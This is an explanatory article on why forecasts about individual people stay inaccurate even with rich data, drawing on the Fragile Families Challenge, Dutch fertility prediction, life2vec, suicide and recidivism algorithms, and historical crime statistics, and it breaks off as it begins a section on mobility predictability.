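# Limits on predicting individual human behavior even with abundant data

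## What does it mean to predict a person, and how is success measured?

Predicting individual behavior means stating in advance what one particular person will do, as opposed to what people in general tend to do. Banks try to do this when they judge whether a borrower will repay, and courts when they judge whether an arrested person will appear for trial. Forecasters once relied mostly on acquaintance and experience. Companies and governments now hold long records of what people buy, where they go and what illnesses they have, and computer models can search those records for patterns that no human reader would find. Even so, forecasts about individuals are often not very accurate, and a shortage of data is only part of the reason.

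We can't say how often a predictor with everything on record about a person would be right about what she will do until we specify the act, the date and what the record contains. Anyone who knows a woman's habits can predict fairly safely that she will sleep at home tonight, but even her husband would find it harder to predict whether she will change jobs in the spring after next.

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) defines a prediction task as a set of features (facts about a person and their surroundings), a later outcome, and a way of choosing the people whose data the predictor learns from. The time horizon is the time between the features and the outcome. Changing any of these creates a new task, and a score on the old task may not carry over.

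How well a person can be predicted can depend heavily on the target. Yan and Rahal (2025) observe in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that someone's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now, and that "whether she will have a child" is a different target from "when she will have a child". The kind of act matters too. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model (an AI system that produces text) varying amounts of information about each of 1,052 American adults and had it answer questions as that adult would. The model predicted opinions and personality traits better from a two-hour interview and a batch of survey answers than from demographic facts alone, but the same material did not improve its predictions of choices in games with real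 money at stake.

### Scores and what they hide

The crudest method of prediction uses no information about the person, only the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the whole population. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, Park and colleagues found that random guessing was right 35% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. Their language model, given only demographic facts about each person, was right 60.4% of the time, about one percentage point better than ignoring the individual.

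Accuracy can be a misleading measure when the act being predicted is rare. Suppose that 50 of a firm's 1,000 employees will resign next month. A model that predicts that no one will resign is right about 950 of them, so it is 95% accurate, yet it identifies none of the people who will leave. A second model flags 60 employees as likely to resign, and 30 of them do. It finds 30 of the 50 people who leave, but its 30 false alarms and 20 misses add up to 50 mistakes, so its accuracy is also 95%.

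A score that does separate these two is R², the share of the differences between people that a prediction accounts for. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025), in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, give the usual formula:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

For the firm, $y_i$ is 1 if employee $i$ resigns and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of $y_i$, here 0.05. The denominator is the squared error from guessing the average for everyone, so a score of 0 means the model is no better than that guess and 1 means perfect prediction. Predicting that nobody will resign gives an R² of about −0.05, slightly worse than guessing 5% for each employee. If the better model gives the 60 employees it flags a probability of 50% and everyone else about 2%, its R² is about 0.27. Researchers compute the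 score on people who were not in the training data, because a flexible enough model can memorize the data it was trained on.

Another common score is the correlation across people, written *r*. It measures how closely the forecasts and the actual values rise and fall together, but not whether the forecasts are at the right level. A model that overestimates everybody's weekly drinking by exactly ten glasses has a perfect correlation and a very poor R². Correlations also look more impressive than they are, because an *r* of 0.5 corresponds to an R² of 0.25 at best. And since a correlation across people reflects who drinks more than whom, it can be high even when the model is almost useless for predicting whether any one of them will drink on Friday.

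### The test-retest ceiling

Some of the shortfall in these scores arises because people answer inconsistently. Someone asked the same question twice, two weeks apart, may give different answers because they were undecided, misread the question, or changed their mind in between. A predictor based only on the person's stable traits will forecast the same answer both times, so if the answers differ, it must be wrong at least once. The best score such a predictor can reach is the test-retest ceiling, which researchers estimate from how consistently people repeat their own answers.

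For numerical scores, a test's reliability limits how accurately its results can be predicted. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, describe reliability as the variation between people divided by the total variation, which also includes variation within each person and measurement error. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, even predictions based on each person's exact stable level would have an R² of only 0.6 and a correlation with the test scores of about 0.77, the square root of 0.6.

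Noise caps the score, and in practice a model can also fit the noise in its training data as if it were a pattern. Gell and colleagues predicted test results from brain scans, then added random noise to the test results. When the reliability of the general cognitive ability scores dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.6, R² fell from 0.23 to 0.12. Extra data made up for little of this loss. When they predicted age, fairly clean data from 652 people gave predictions about as good as noisy data from nearly 4,500.

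Retest consistency is an imperfect ceiling, however, because with fixed answers such as "yes" and "no", the best attainable accuracy can be higher than the rate at which people repeat themselves. If a man answers "yes" on 80% of occasions, independently each time, two of his answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but always predicting "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Park and colleagues call their retest figure a benchmark, which seems safer. The ceiling also applies only to predictors of stable traits. A predictor with data showing that the man had slept badly, or had just read some alarming news, might do better than his own answer from two weeks before.

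### Two sources of error

Why, then, does a forecast miss? Lundberg and colleagues start from people who are "observationally identical", meaning that they share the same value on every feature in the record. The predictor has nothing with which to tell these people apart, so the best it can do is forecast the group's average outcome for each of them. An actual forecast can go wrong because the person differs from that average, or because the model has the average wrong. Averaged over people, the squared error splits exactly into these two parts:

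$$\underbrace{E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]}_{\text{prediction error}}=\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

$X$ stands for the features, $Y$ for what the person does, $\hat f(X)$ for the forecast, and $E$ for an average. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people with identical records, which even the best possible predictor using those records could not remove. Learning error is the extra error that arises when a model has the wrong form or was trained on too few examples.

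Suppose, for example, that 70% of the people with a certain record will vote. The best forecast for each of them is 0.7, which has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that forecasts 0.6 instead has an error of 0.22. Improving that model as much as the same records allow would remove less than a twentieth of its error.

"More data" can mean more people or more facts about each person. Adding people to the training sample reduces only learning error. Recording more facts about each person reduces irreducible error, but it may increase learning error, because the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of facts. Lundberg and colleagues worked with 12,942 features per child, from the study that supplied the data for a prediction contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. Even if every feature were a yes or no, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far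 more than the number of people who have ever lived. Practically every child's record is therefore unique, and the model has to rely on assumptions about which differences between children can be ignored.

### Irreducible relative to what?

The word "irreducible" can mislead, because the size of the irreducible error depends on which facts are recorded. In the voter example, the records could also show whether an obstacle, such as a sick child or an extra shift, came up on polling day. If the 80% of the group with no obstacle vote at a rate of 85%, and the other 20% vote at a rate of 10%, the overall rate is still 70%. But the added fact reduces the irreducible error from 0.21 to 0.12, even though the voters behave no more regularly than before.

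Yan and Rahal argue, against the vocabulary of Lundberg and colleagues, that claims about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets". They separate epistemic error, which comes from lack of knowledge and which better measurement or models could in theory eliminate, from aleatoric error, the randomness that would still remain. On this view, much of what is called irreducible error is epistemic. Since no one can tell when all the epistemic error has been eliminated, no one can know the true limit of prediction, and a failed prediction does not by itself prove that a person is unpredictable.

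Domingue and colleagues make a similar point with coins. A mix of heads and tails is purely random if the model is one fair coin, but not random at all if the model is two coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails.

Yan and Rahal are surely right about the logic, but Lundberg and colleagues had already said that changing the task can lower irreducible error, so they disagree more about emphasis than mathematics. Their argument also weakens the case for optimism, because if we don't know how much of today's error is aleatoric, we can't promise that richer records will remove most of it. Yan and Rahal grant that some outcomes may be genuinely random and that some data may be impossible to collect. Repeated failure with ever better records would still be evidence of a low ceiling on prediction, though it could never prove one.

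### Laplace's intellect and four kinds of limit

The extreme case is a predictor with complete information. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of everything in it at one instant, and could analyze it all. For such an intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace made no exception for people, arguing that even "the freest will" cannot act without a motive that determines it. In his view, probability reflects both our knowledge and our ignorance.

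Predicting a person's behavior with certainty from the physical state of the world would require an enormous amount of information. *Causal Determinism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the entire solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would, because the starlight was still outside it. Determining her behavior a month ahead would require the state of everything within a light-month of her. Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens afterwards. It is separate from predictability, because a deterministic world can be impossible to predict from inside it, and parts of a world without determinism can be highly predictable.

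Real predictors fall short of Laplace's intellect for four kinds of reasons. The most familiar is missing data: the relevant fact existed, but nobody recorded it, or the record is too coarse. A predictor may also have too few comparable cases to tell what even a complete record of one life implies. Both shortages shrink, at least in principle, as data accumulate. But chaos, the exponential growth of tiny differences in a system's starting state, may put some of the missing data out of reach.

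Physical randomness could limit prediction even with a complete record of a person. If some events in a person's brain or surroundings have no prior cause that settles them, two people identical down to the last particle could still act differently. Logical limits would hold even if every event had such a cause. If a man is determined and able to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells him he will do, no forecast he hears can come true, however much the predictor knows about him.

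How close a predictor must come to Laplace's intellect depends on the standard of success. Near certainty means being right about 99 times in 100 about whether a particular person will do a particular thing. Most people face a given decision only once, so testing that rate requires pooling many similar forecasts and counting how many came true. The standard is demanding only when the act is in real doubt. Anyone can predict with 99% accuracy that a given adult will not move abroad this month, because few adults do. For an act that half of people perform, forecasts made with 99% confidence and right 99 times in 100 correspond to an R² of about 0.96.

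## How well do rich data predict the course of a life?

The Fragile Families Challenge was a 2017 contest to predict how children and their parents would be doing when the child was 15. The 160 teams worked from the same data and tried to predict the same hidden results (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*).

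The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They spoke to mothers and fathers, and in later rounds to teachers and the children. They also visited homes to test the children's vocabulary, weigh and measure them, and take notes on the neighborhood. The contest data set contained 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. Experts had designed the study to explain how such children's lives unfold, and social scientists had already published more than 750 articles using its data.

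Interviewers had also visited the families when the children were 15, but the study team had not yet released those answers, so the organizers could withhold them. They chose six outcomes and gave the teams the results for half the families as training data. The teams had to predict the results for the other half. The organizers used some of these to score entries on a public leaderboard during the contest and kept the rest, the holdout set, hidden until the end. The task was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the models learned from other families' results at age 15, which nobody could have had when the children were 9.

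The table gives the best R² any team reached on the holdout set. The last column converts it into the typical (root mean squared) error.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Typical error, compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Household's material hardship (such as hunger or unpaid bills) | 0.23 | 12% smaller |
| Child's grade point average | 0.19 | 10% smaller |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | 0.06 | 3% smaller |
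| Eviction of the household | 0.05 | 2.5% smaller |
| Caregiver's participation in job training | 0.05 | 2.5% smaller |
| Caregiver's layoff from a job | 0.03 | 1.5% smaller |

Even these scores slightly overstate predictive accuracy, because the organizers used the same families to pick the best of 160 entries and to score it.

The organizers also built a simple regression model with four variables picked by an expert. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse.

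### Why the same families defeated every team

The teams used very different techniques, but for every outcome, even the two most different forecasts were closer to each other than the best forecast was to the actual results. Combining the forecasts hardly improved accuracy, because combining helps when models make different mistakes, and these models made similar ones. All the teams were accurate about many of the same children and badly wrong about the same few others, so the size of an error depended heavily on the family and only weakly on the method.

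This is what one would expect when the data carry little information about the outcome, because a model trained to minimize squared error will then keep its forecasts close to the average. Suppose the average grade is 2.9 and every team forecasts between 2.5 and 3.2 for nearly everyone. Whatever the technique, the forecasts will be close for a child with a 2.9 and far off for a child with a 1.0. In the Challenge, the hardest cases were the children with unusually high or low grades and the families that went through an eviction or a layoff, while the well-predicted families were mostly those to whom nothing unusual had happened.

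Agreement among 160 teams makes it unlikely that a poor choice of technique was the main problem. Their agreement doesn't prove that the remaining error was irreducible, because every team learned from the same 2,121 families and could have had the same learning error.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the organizers had simply chosen six unpredictable outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same cohort, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the model they selected did no better than guessing the average.

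A few outcomes were far more predictable, among them whether the child's caregiver was married to the other biological parent (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did as well as the full procedure. Across all 484 outcomes, the median gain over a regression on a single, automatically selected variable was 0.01. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child, possibly because adult lives are more settled, although Cantrell and colleagues can't rule out other explanations. A specialist working on one outcome might beat their standardized procedure, but it did about as well as the Challenge's winners on the outcomes that both studies predicted.

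### What the families said

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts had failed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the Challenge's best model had predicted. Each lead interviewer knew neither the child's real grade nor the forecast, which made them less likely to steer the family toward an explanation.

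Some irreducible error came from events after the last survey used for prediction. A boy given the pseudonym Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. During the term covered by the age-15 survey, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games instead. He reported a grade average of 1.75, while the model had forecast 3.15. His mother then stopped letting him work in the basement, and his grades recovered.

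The survey also missed relevant facts that existed at the time. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbor looked after Lola before school each day, and her grandparents let the family use their address to enroll her in a better school. Lola's grade average was 3.75, well above the forecast of 3.04. Lundberg and colleagues identify coarse measurement as a third source of error. The lowest answer a nine-year-old could give about her relationship with her mother was "not very close," which covered both mild distance and a home with physical fights and calls to the police.

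Dropping most of the variables would not have eliminated learning error. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would still need to estimate 500,500 quantities.

Stories like these are easier to find than to use in forecasts. Other children have presumably moved their schoolwork to a basement, or had a kind neighbor, without much effect on their grades, and interviews that concentrate on surprising cases can't show how often this happens. The interviews also didn't reveal a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts. Different things mattered for different children, so a survey would need a vast number of extra questions, each useful for only a few children. Some of the error also depends on when the forecast is made. A visitor to Charles's house that term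 could have learned about the basement, which nobody could have known about when he was 9.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning. A 2024 contest called PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) largely removed that constraint. Entrants had to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

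Teams could use two sources of data. Government registers covered nearly 5.9 million people, practically everyone in the age group, and recorded income, jobs, education, housing and family ties, with some records going back to the mid-1990s. The teams trained their models on about 4 million of these people. A national survey provided known outcomes for only 987 people in the training data and 395 in the final test, but it included questions about values, relationships and whether people intended to have children, which no register covers. The 147 researchers who took part submitted 69 valid models for the survey and 11 for the registers.

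The organizers scored the entries by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of people forecast to have a child who did have one) with recall $R$ (the share of people who had a child whom the model had picked out):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best register model scored 0.59. If 150 out of 1,000 people have a child, such a model would predict a child for about 173 people. It would be correct for about 96 of them and miss the other 54 people who have a child. Overall, 87% of its forecasts would be correct, compared with 85% for forecasting that nobody will have a child.

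The best survey model scored 0.76. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 91% did, but it identified only 66% of those who had a child. These figures imply that about 91% of its negative predictions were also correct. Because the test included so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the score is wide, from 0.68 to 0.83.

The winning model scored about three times as high on the registers as a logistic regression on a few demographic facts, which scored 0.19, but this comparison overstates the winning model's advantage. The regression predicted a child only when it put the probability above 50%, which it would seldom do for something that happens to 15% of people, whereas several teams tuned their cutoff to get the highest F1. Predicting a child for everyone would have scored 0.26. For the survey, a regression on one variable, whether and when the person intended to have a child,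 is a tougher baseline. It scored 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it.

As in the Fragile Families Challenge, different methods failed on the same people. The five best models using register data all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, and combining models again did not improve predictions.

### How much of the error was chance?

A couple who have firmly decided to have a child may still not have one within three years. Sivak and colleagues estimated how well births could be predicted if everyone's plans were known by simulating a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and luck determined who had a child. Every couple who wanted a child began trying immediately. The simulation randomly determined when they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a live birth, using probabilities from reproductive research. It also assigned a few births to couples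 whose contraception had failed.

They then fitted a model to the ages, partnerships and intentions of these simulated people, so that its only errors came from chance. It scored 0.88 to 0.96 for a population like the one in the registers, and 0.86 to 0.94 for one like the survey's. The higher figures assume that 1% of births result from failed contraception. The lower figures assume 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. The best real models scored below even the lower figures.

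This ceiling is an estimate that depends on the simulation's assumptions. It could be too low, because some of what the simulation treats as luck, such as differences in fertility between people of the same age, has genetic and environmental causes that a fuller record might capture. Sivak and colleagues accept this, but doubt that anyone will ever have data on the events in single cycles and cells that decide the rest. The ceiling could also be too high, because the simulation leaves out couples who separate, change their minds or put off trying. It shows that biology limits forecasts of births, but not that behavior itself is hard to predict, since a predictor could in principle know which couples will try for a child and still be wrong about which of them succeed.

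### life2vec and its successors

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) drew a much more confident conclusion from Danish registers. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, they argue that with sufficiently detailed data "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". Their model, life2vec, represents each register entry from 2008 to 2015, such as a salary payment or a hospital diagnosis, as a short sentence in an artificial language, tagged with the date and the person's age. They first trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to fill in missing words and recognize when events were out of order. They then trained it to predict which people, none older than 55, would die in the four years after January 1, 2016.

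The Danish model beat actuarial tables and other models trained on the same records by 11%. It scored 0.41 on a measure similar to a correlation between forecast and outcome, corrected for people who had emigrated or disappeared. An ordinary correlation of 0.41 corresponds to an R² of about 0.17 at best, slightly below what the Challenge's winners achieved for school grades. The comparison is rough because the correction and the rarity of death both affect the score, but the Danish and American results still look much closer to each other than the papers' conclusions do.

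Life2vec's accuracy of 78.8% comes from a balanced test, in which half of the people had died and half had survived, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. But more than 95% of people in this age group survive four years. Suppose that 5% die and that the model is right about 78.8% of those who die and 78.8% of those who survive. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly predict 39 of the 50 deaths but also give 201 false warnings, so only about one warning in six would be right. Predicting that everyone will survive would be right 95% of the time. If only 1% die, about one warning in 28 would be right. A stricter cutoff would reduce the false alarms but would also miss more deaths.

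The balanced test does show that life2vec can separate people at higher risk from people at lower risk, which might be valuable to an insurer or a health service. It says much less about any one person. "I would not quit my job and go to the Bahamas based on this," Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher at Duke University, says in Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*

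Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who had died although the model placed them in or near a low-risk group. Two had died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. Death is an odd test of whether data can predict behavior, and the model predicted it more accurately for people with more health events in their records. Savcisens and colleagues also used the model to predict answers to four personality questions, but it was significantly better than an older type of neural network on only two of them.

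PreFer allows a fairer comparison of methods, because one entry adapted life2vec to the Dutch registers and another trained an existing large language model further on the same records. Both scored 0.57, just below the 0.59 of the winner, a conventional combination of decision trees.

Later models represent lives in other ways. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) presents a model related to life2vec that can generate whole sequences of events, and *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) converts register data into ordinary text for pretrained language models. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) takes the same text-based approach, fine-tuning a language model on about 65,000 people from a German household survey. Given a person's history up to a random point, the model correctly predicted both the type of the next event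 and the person's age at that event 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method.

That is a big improvement, but nearly all of it comes from better predictions of when events happen. The language model predicted the type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost. Some events are also easy to predict. The start of military service, for example, is nearly always followed by its end. And because the task is to predict the next event, it doesn't test whether the model can predict if anything will happen at all. When Liu and colleagues used the model to predict the date of a particular future event, it was off by 4.2 years on average.

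### Were the data too small, or the wrong kind?

Sample size matters up to a point. Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes. With about as few people as in the survey, its F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.50, but beyond roughly 100,000 people the gains became marginal, although millions more were available. The Fragile Families teams might well have done better with fifty times as many families, but it seems very unlikely that this would have raised an R² of 0.05 to anywhere near 0.96, which corresponds to near certainty about an act with even odds. The gains leveled off for particular models and variables, and a more flexible model with richer data might keep improving with larger samples.

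The choice of variables made more difference. Survey models trained on about a thousand people did at least as well as register models trained on millions. Part of the survey's advantage was an artifact, because F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, and 22% of the survey sample had a child, against 15% in the registers. When Sivak and colleagues matched these rates, the best survey model's F1 score dropped to 0.63, close to the register model's 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the register model still had the larger squared error. The survey's strength came largely from its questions about intentions. Models retrained without those questions did substantially worse, even with the survey's many thousands of other variables.

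Among people with both survey and register data, adding the register model's forecast to the survey model raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68, still well short of the estimated ceiling.

The prediction errors in these studies may be due to missing data. PreFer left out medical records and genetic data, the Challenge left out genetic and geographic data, and none of the studies had people's private messages or conversations. The results don't rule out that a predictor with all of this could do much better.

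The interviews suggest how much such data would help. A record of the help Lola got from her neighbor and grandparents could have improved the forecast of her grades, if the predictor had enough similar cases to learn how much such help matters. Another child in the study, Bella, did badly at school after her father died. Because he died after the age-9 survey, the last one the models could use, a model would have had to predict his death in order to predict her grades.

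## Why are groups and daily routines easier to predict than single decisions?

Forecasts about whole countries can be very accurate, even though forecasts about individual lives often fail. Around 1830, the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet studied the crime statistics that the French government had recently begun to publish. French courts tried about 7,000 people a year for serious crimes, and the number changed little from year to year. Even the number of murders and the mix of murder weapons stayed much the same. Quetelet wrote that people pay their tribute to crime more regularly than they pay their taxes. The French lawyer André-Michel Guerry found similar regularity in suicides.

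These figures disturbed many readers, because murder and suicide seemed to be matters of personal choice. If a statistician could predict next year's total, it seemed that somebody would have to kill to reach it. The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle argued in 1857 that the state of society determines how many people will kill themselves, and that personal circumstances only determine who they will be. Quetelet, more cautiously, thought that people do choose but that the effects of their choices cancel out in a large population. The German philosopher Moritz Wilhelm Drobisch objected that an average only describes what people do and can't force anyone to do it.

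### Steady totals from unpredictable people

Suppose that each of a million people has a 1% chance of committing some act this year, and that they all act independently. With $N$ people and a chance $p$, the expected total is $Np$, or 10,000. The typical deviation from it (the standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)}=\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.99}\approx 100$$

Suppose each of a million people independently has a 1% chance of doing something in a given year. In about 95 years out of 100, the total will be between 9,800 and 10,200, within 2% of the expected 10,000. The best forecast for any one person is still 1%, and nobody can say who the 10,000 will be. The total is steady because people who unexpectedly act offset people who unexpectedly don't. This works better in larger groups, because the expected total grows in proportion to the size of the group, while the typical deviation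 grows only with the square root of that size. In a village of 100 people, the same calculation gives one act a year, give or take one.

A steady total can't settle the dispute about free will, because very different populations can produce it. If 10,000 people were certain to act and everyone else was certain not to, the total would be exactly 10,000, and a well-informed predictor could name every one of them. If 20,000 people each had a 50% chance of acting and the rest had none, the total would be 10,000, give or take about 70. An official who saw only a few years of totals could hardly tell these populations apart. Quetelet's figures did show that the conditions that set people's chances, such as poverty or policing, changed slowly. Buckle mistakenly treated the total as a cause of the acts that make it up.

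### When people influence one another

The cancelling depends on independence. If the acts of any two people have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

A correlation of 0.001 is too weak to notice between two people, but in the population of a million it raises the typical deviation from 100 to about 3,150, nearly a third of the expected total. Adding more people hardly helps, because everyone's behavior shifts partly in the same direction. A recession or imitation can produce such a correlation.

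*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested the effect of imitation. The researchers built a website where 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants rated each song they played and could then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

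The site randomly assigned the participants who saw download counts to one of eight "worlds". Each world started with the same songs and no downloads, and its counts included only the downloads made in that world. The experiment could therefore start the same market eight times, which nobody can do with a real one. If quality determined a song's success, each song should have done about equally well in every world.

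A song's share of downloads differed more between the eight worlds where people saw download counts than between random halves of the group that saw none. In all eight worlds, popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than in the group without counts. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The songs that people without counts judged best never did very badly, and those they judged worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

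Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability. That is right for a forecaster who knows what the songs are like and what sort of people will visit, but less clear for one who knows exactly who will enter each world, in what order, and how each person reacts to a download count, since the eight worlds contained different people. A forecaster could also wait for the first few hundred downloads before making a prediction. Those early choices matter a great deal. When Salganik and Watts (2008) showed participants an inverted popularity ranking in *Leading the Herd Astray*, the false popularity became real over time for most songs.

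### What a risk group says about one person

Hospitals and courts use statistics about groups to make decisions about individuals. Suicide is a hard test of this practice because it is rare and doctors badly want to predict it. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved in that time. In a summary for psychologists, Franklin and Ribeiro write that random guessing is right about 50% of the time and that no known risk factor gives correct predictions much more than 60% of the time. But most of the studies had tested risk factors one at a time, so there was some hope that machine learning would do better by combining them.

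It has done better, though not by enough to identify individuals. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a defined group of patients, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide and about 5% of those who did not. People who died were therefore nine or ten times as likely to have been flagged as people who survived. This ratio is called the positive likelihood ratio, $LR^+$. The chance $v$ that a flag is correct depends on it and on the base rate $b$:

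$$\frac{v}{1-v}=LR^+\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

The table uses a likelihood ratio of 10 for every group, so the algorithm is equally good at telling people apart in each row.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
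| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

In the general population, only one warning in 1,000 would be correct. Even with a likelihood ratio of 50, far above the pooled results, only one in 200 would be correct.

Some individual studies look much more impressive, often because of how researchers chose the patients. In studies that compared people who had harmed themselves with a separately selected control group, the algorithms identified 82% of the cases, compared with 46% in studies that followed a defined group. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias. They conclude that the algorithms are no better than older questionnaires and are too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who gets treatment.

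The algorithms do identify groups at higher risk. In one American study of patients seen by mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of the suicides in the next 90 days. But only about 0.3% of that group died by suicide in those 90 days. A hospital might reasonably offer everyone in the group a cheap and harmless service, such as a phone call. It would have much less reason to detain them all, because nearly all of them would have survived without being detained.

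Rearrest is much more common than suicide, so false alarms are less likely to far outnumber correct warnings. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, examined COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They gave internet workers short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Florida and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. The majority vote of 20 workers was right for 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which used 137 facts about each defendant.

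About 48% of these defendants reoffended, so predicting that none of them would reoffend was right 52% of the time. COMPAS was right about 13 percentage points more often than this prediction, which ignores differences between individuals. The workers and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of the defendants, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). For nearly a third of the defendants, the prediction depended on which method a court used, even though the two were about equally accurate.

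Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result. They then asked only about arrests for violent crime, which had a base rate of 11%. COMPAS's accuracy rose to 89%, but predicting that no one would be arrested was just as accurate. The workers, who overestimated the risk, were right 83% of the time when told after each answer whether it was correct, and 60% of the time when not told.

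The evidence suggests that crime-prediction algorithms have a weak signal to find, although one researcher in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) concludes that the algorithms are sophisticated enough and "there's no signal." When Lin and colleagues gave a statistical model ten more facts about each offender, including employment and drug use, it became better at ranking people by risk. In a group of whom 9% returned to prison, the half that the model rated riskier contained 80% of those who returned. About 14% of the riskier half returned, compared with 4% of the other half. That difference is large enough to matter to a prison service, but predicting that any particular person in the riskier half would return would still be wrong about six times out of seven.

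Complex models don't seem to predict individual behavior much better than simple ones. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (2022), a review of reoffending studies, found that simple regressions did about as well as more complex methods. A typical model had a 74% chance of ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, compared with 50% for guessing.

Statistical models have a clearer advantage when the forecast is a probability. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalyzed Dressel and Farid's data, treating the share of workers who expected a defendant to reoffend as the crowd's probability. The crowd was overconfident, while the statistical models were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were closer to actual reoffending rates. But calibration is measured over groups. If a model gives 1,000 defendants a 30% risk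 and 300 of them reoffend, those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish the 300 from the other 700.

### The claim that people are 93% predictable

People's movements seem to be a very different case. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people, later dropping the 5,000 whose records had the most gaps. Each call revealed the nearest phone tower, which placed the caller within an area of about 3 square kilometers. The researchers divided the records into hours and asked how well an ideal algorithm could predict a person's location in the next hour from their earlier locations.

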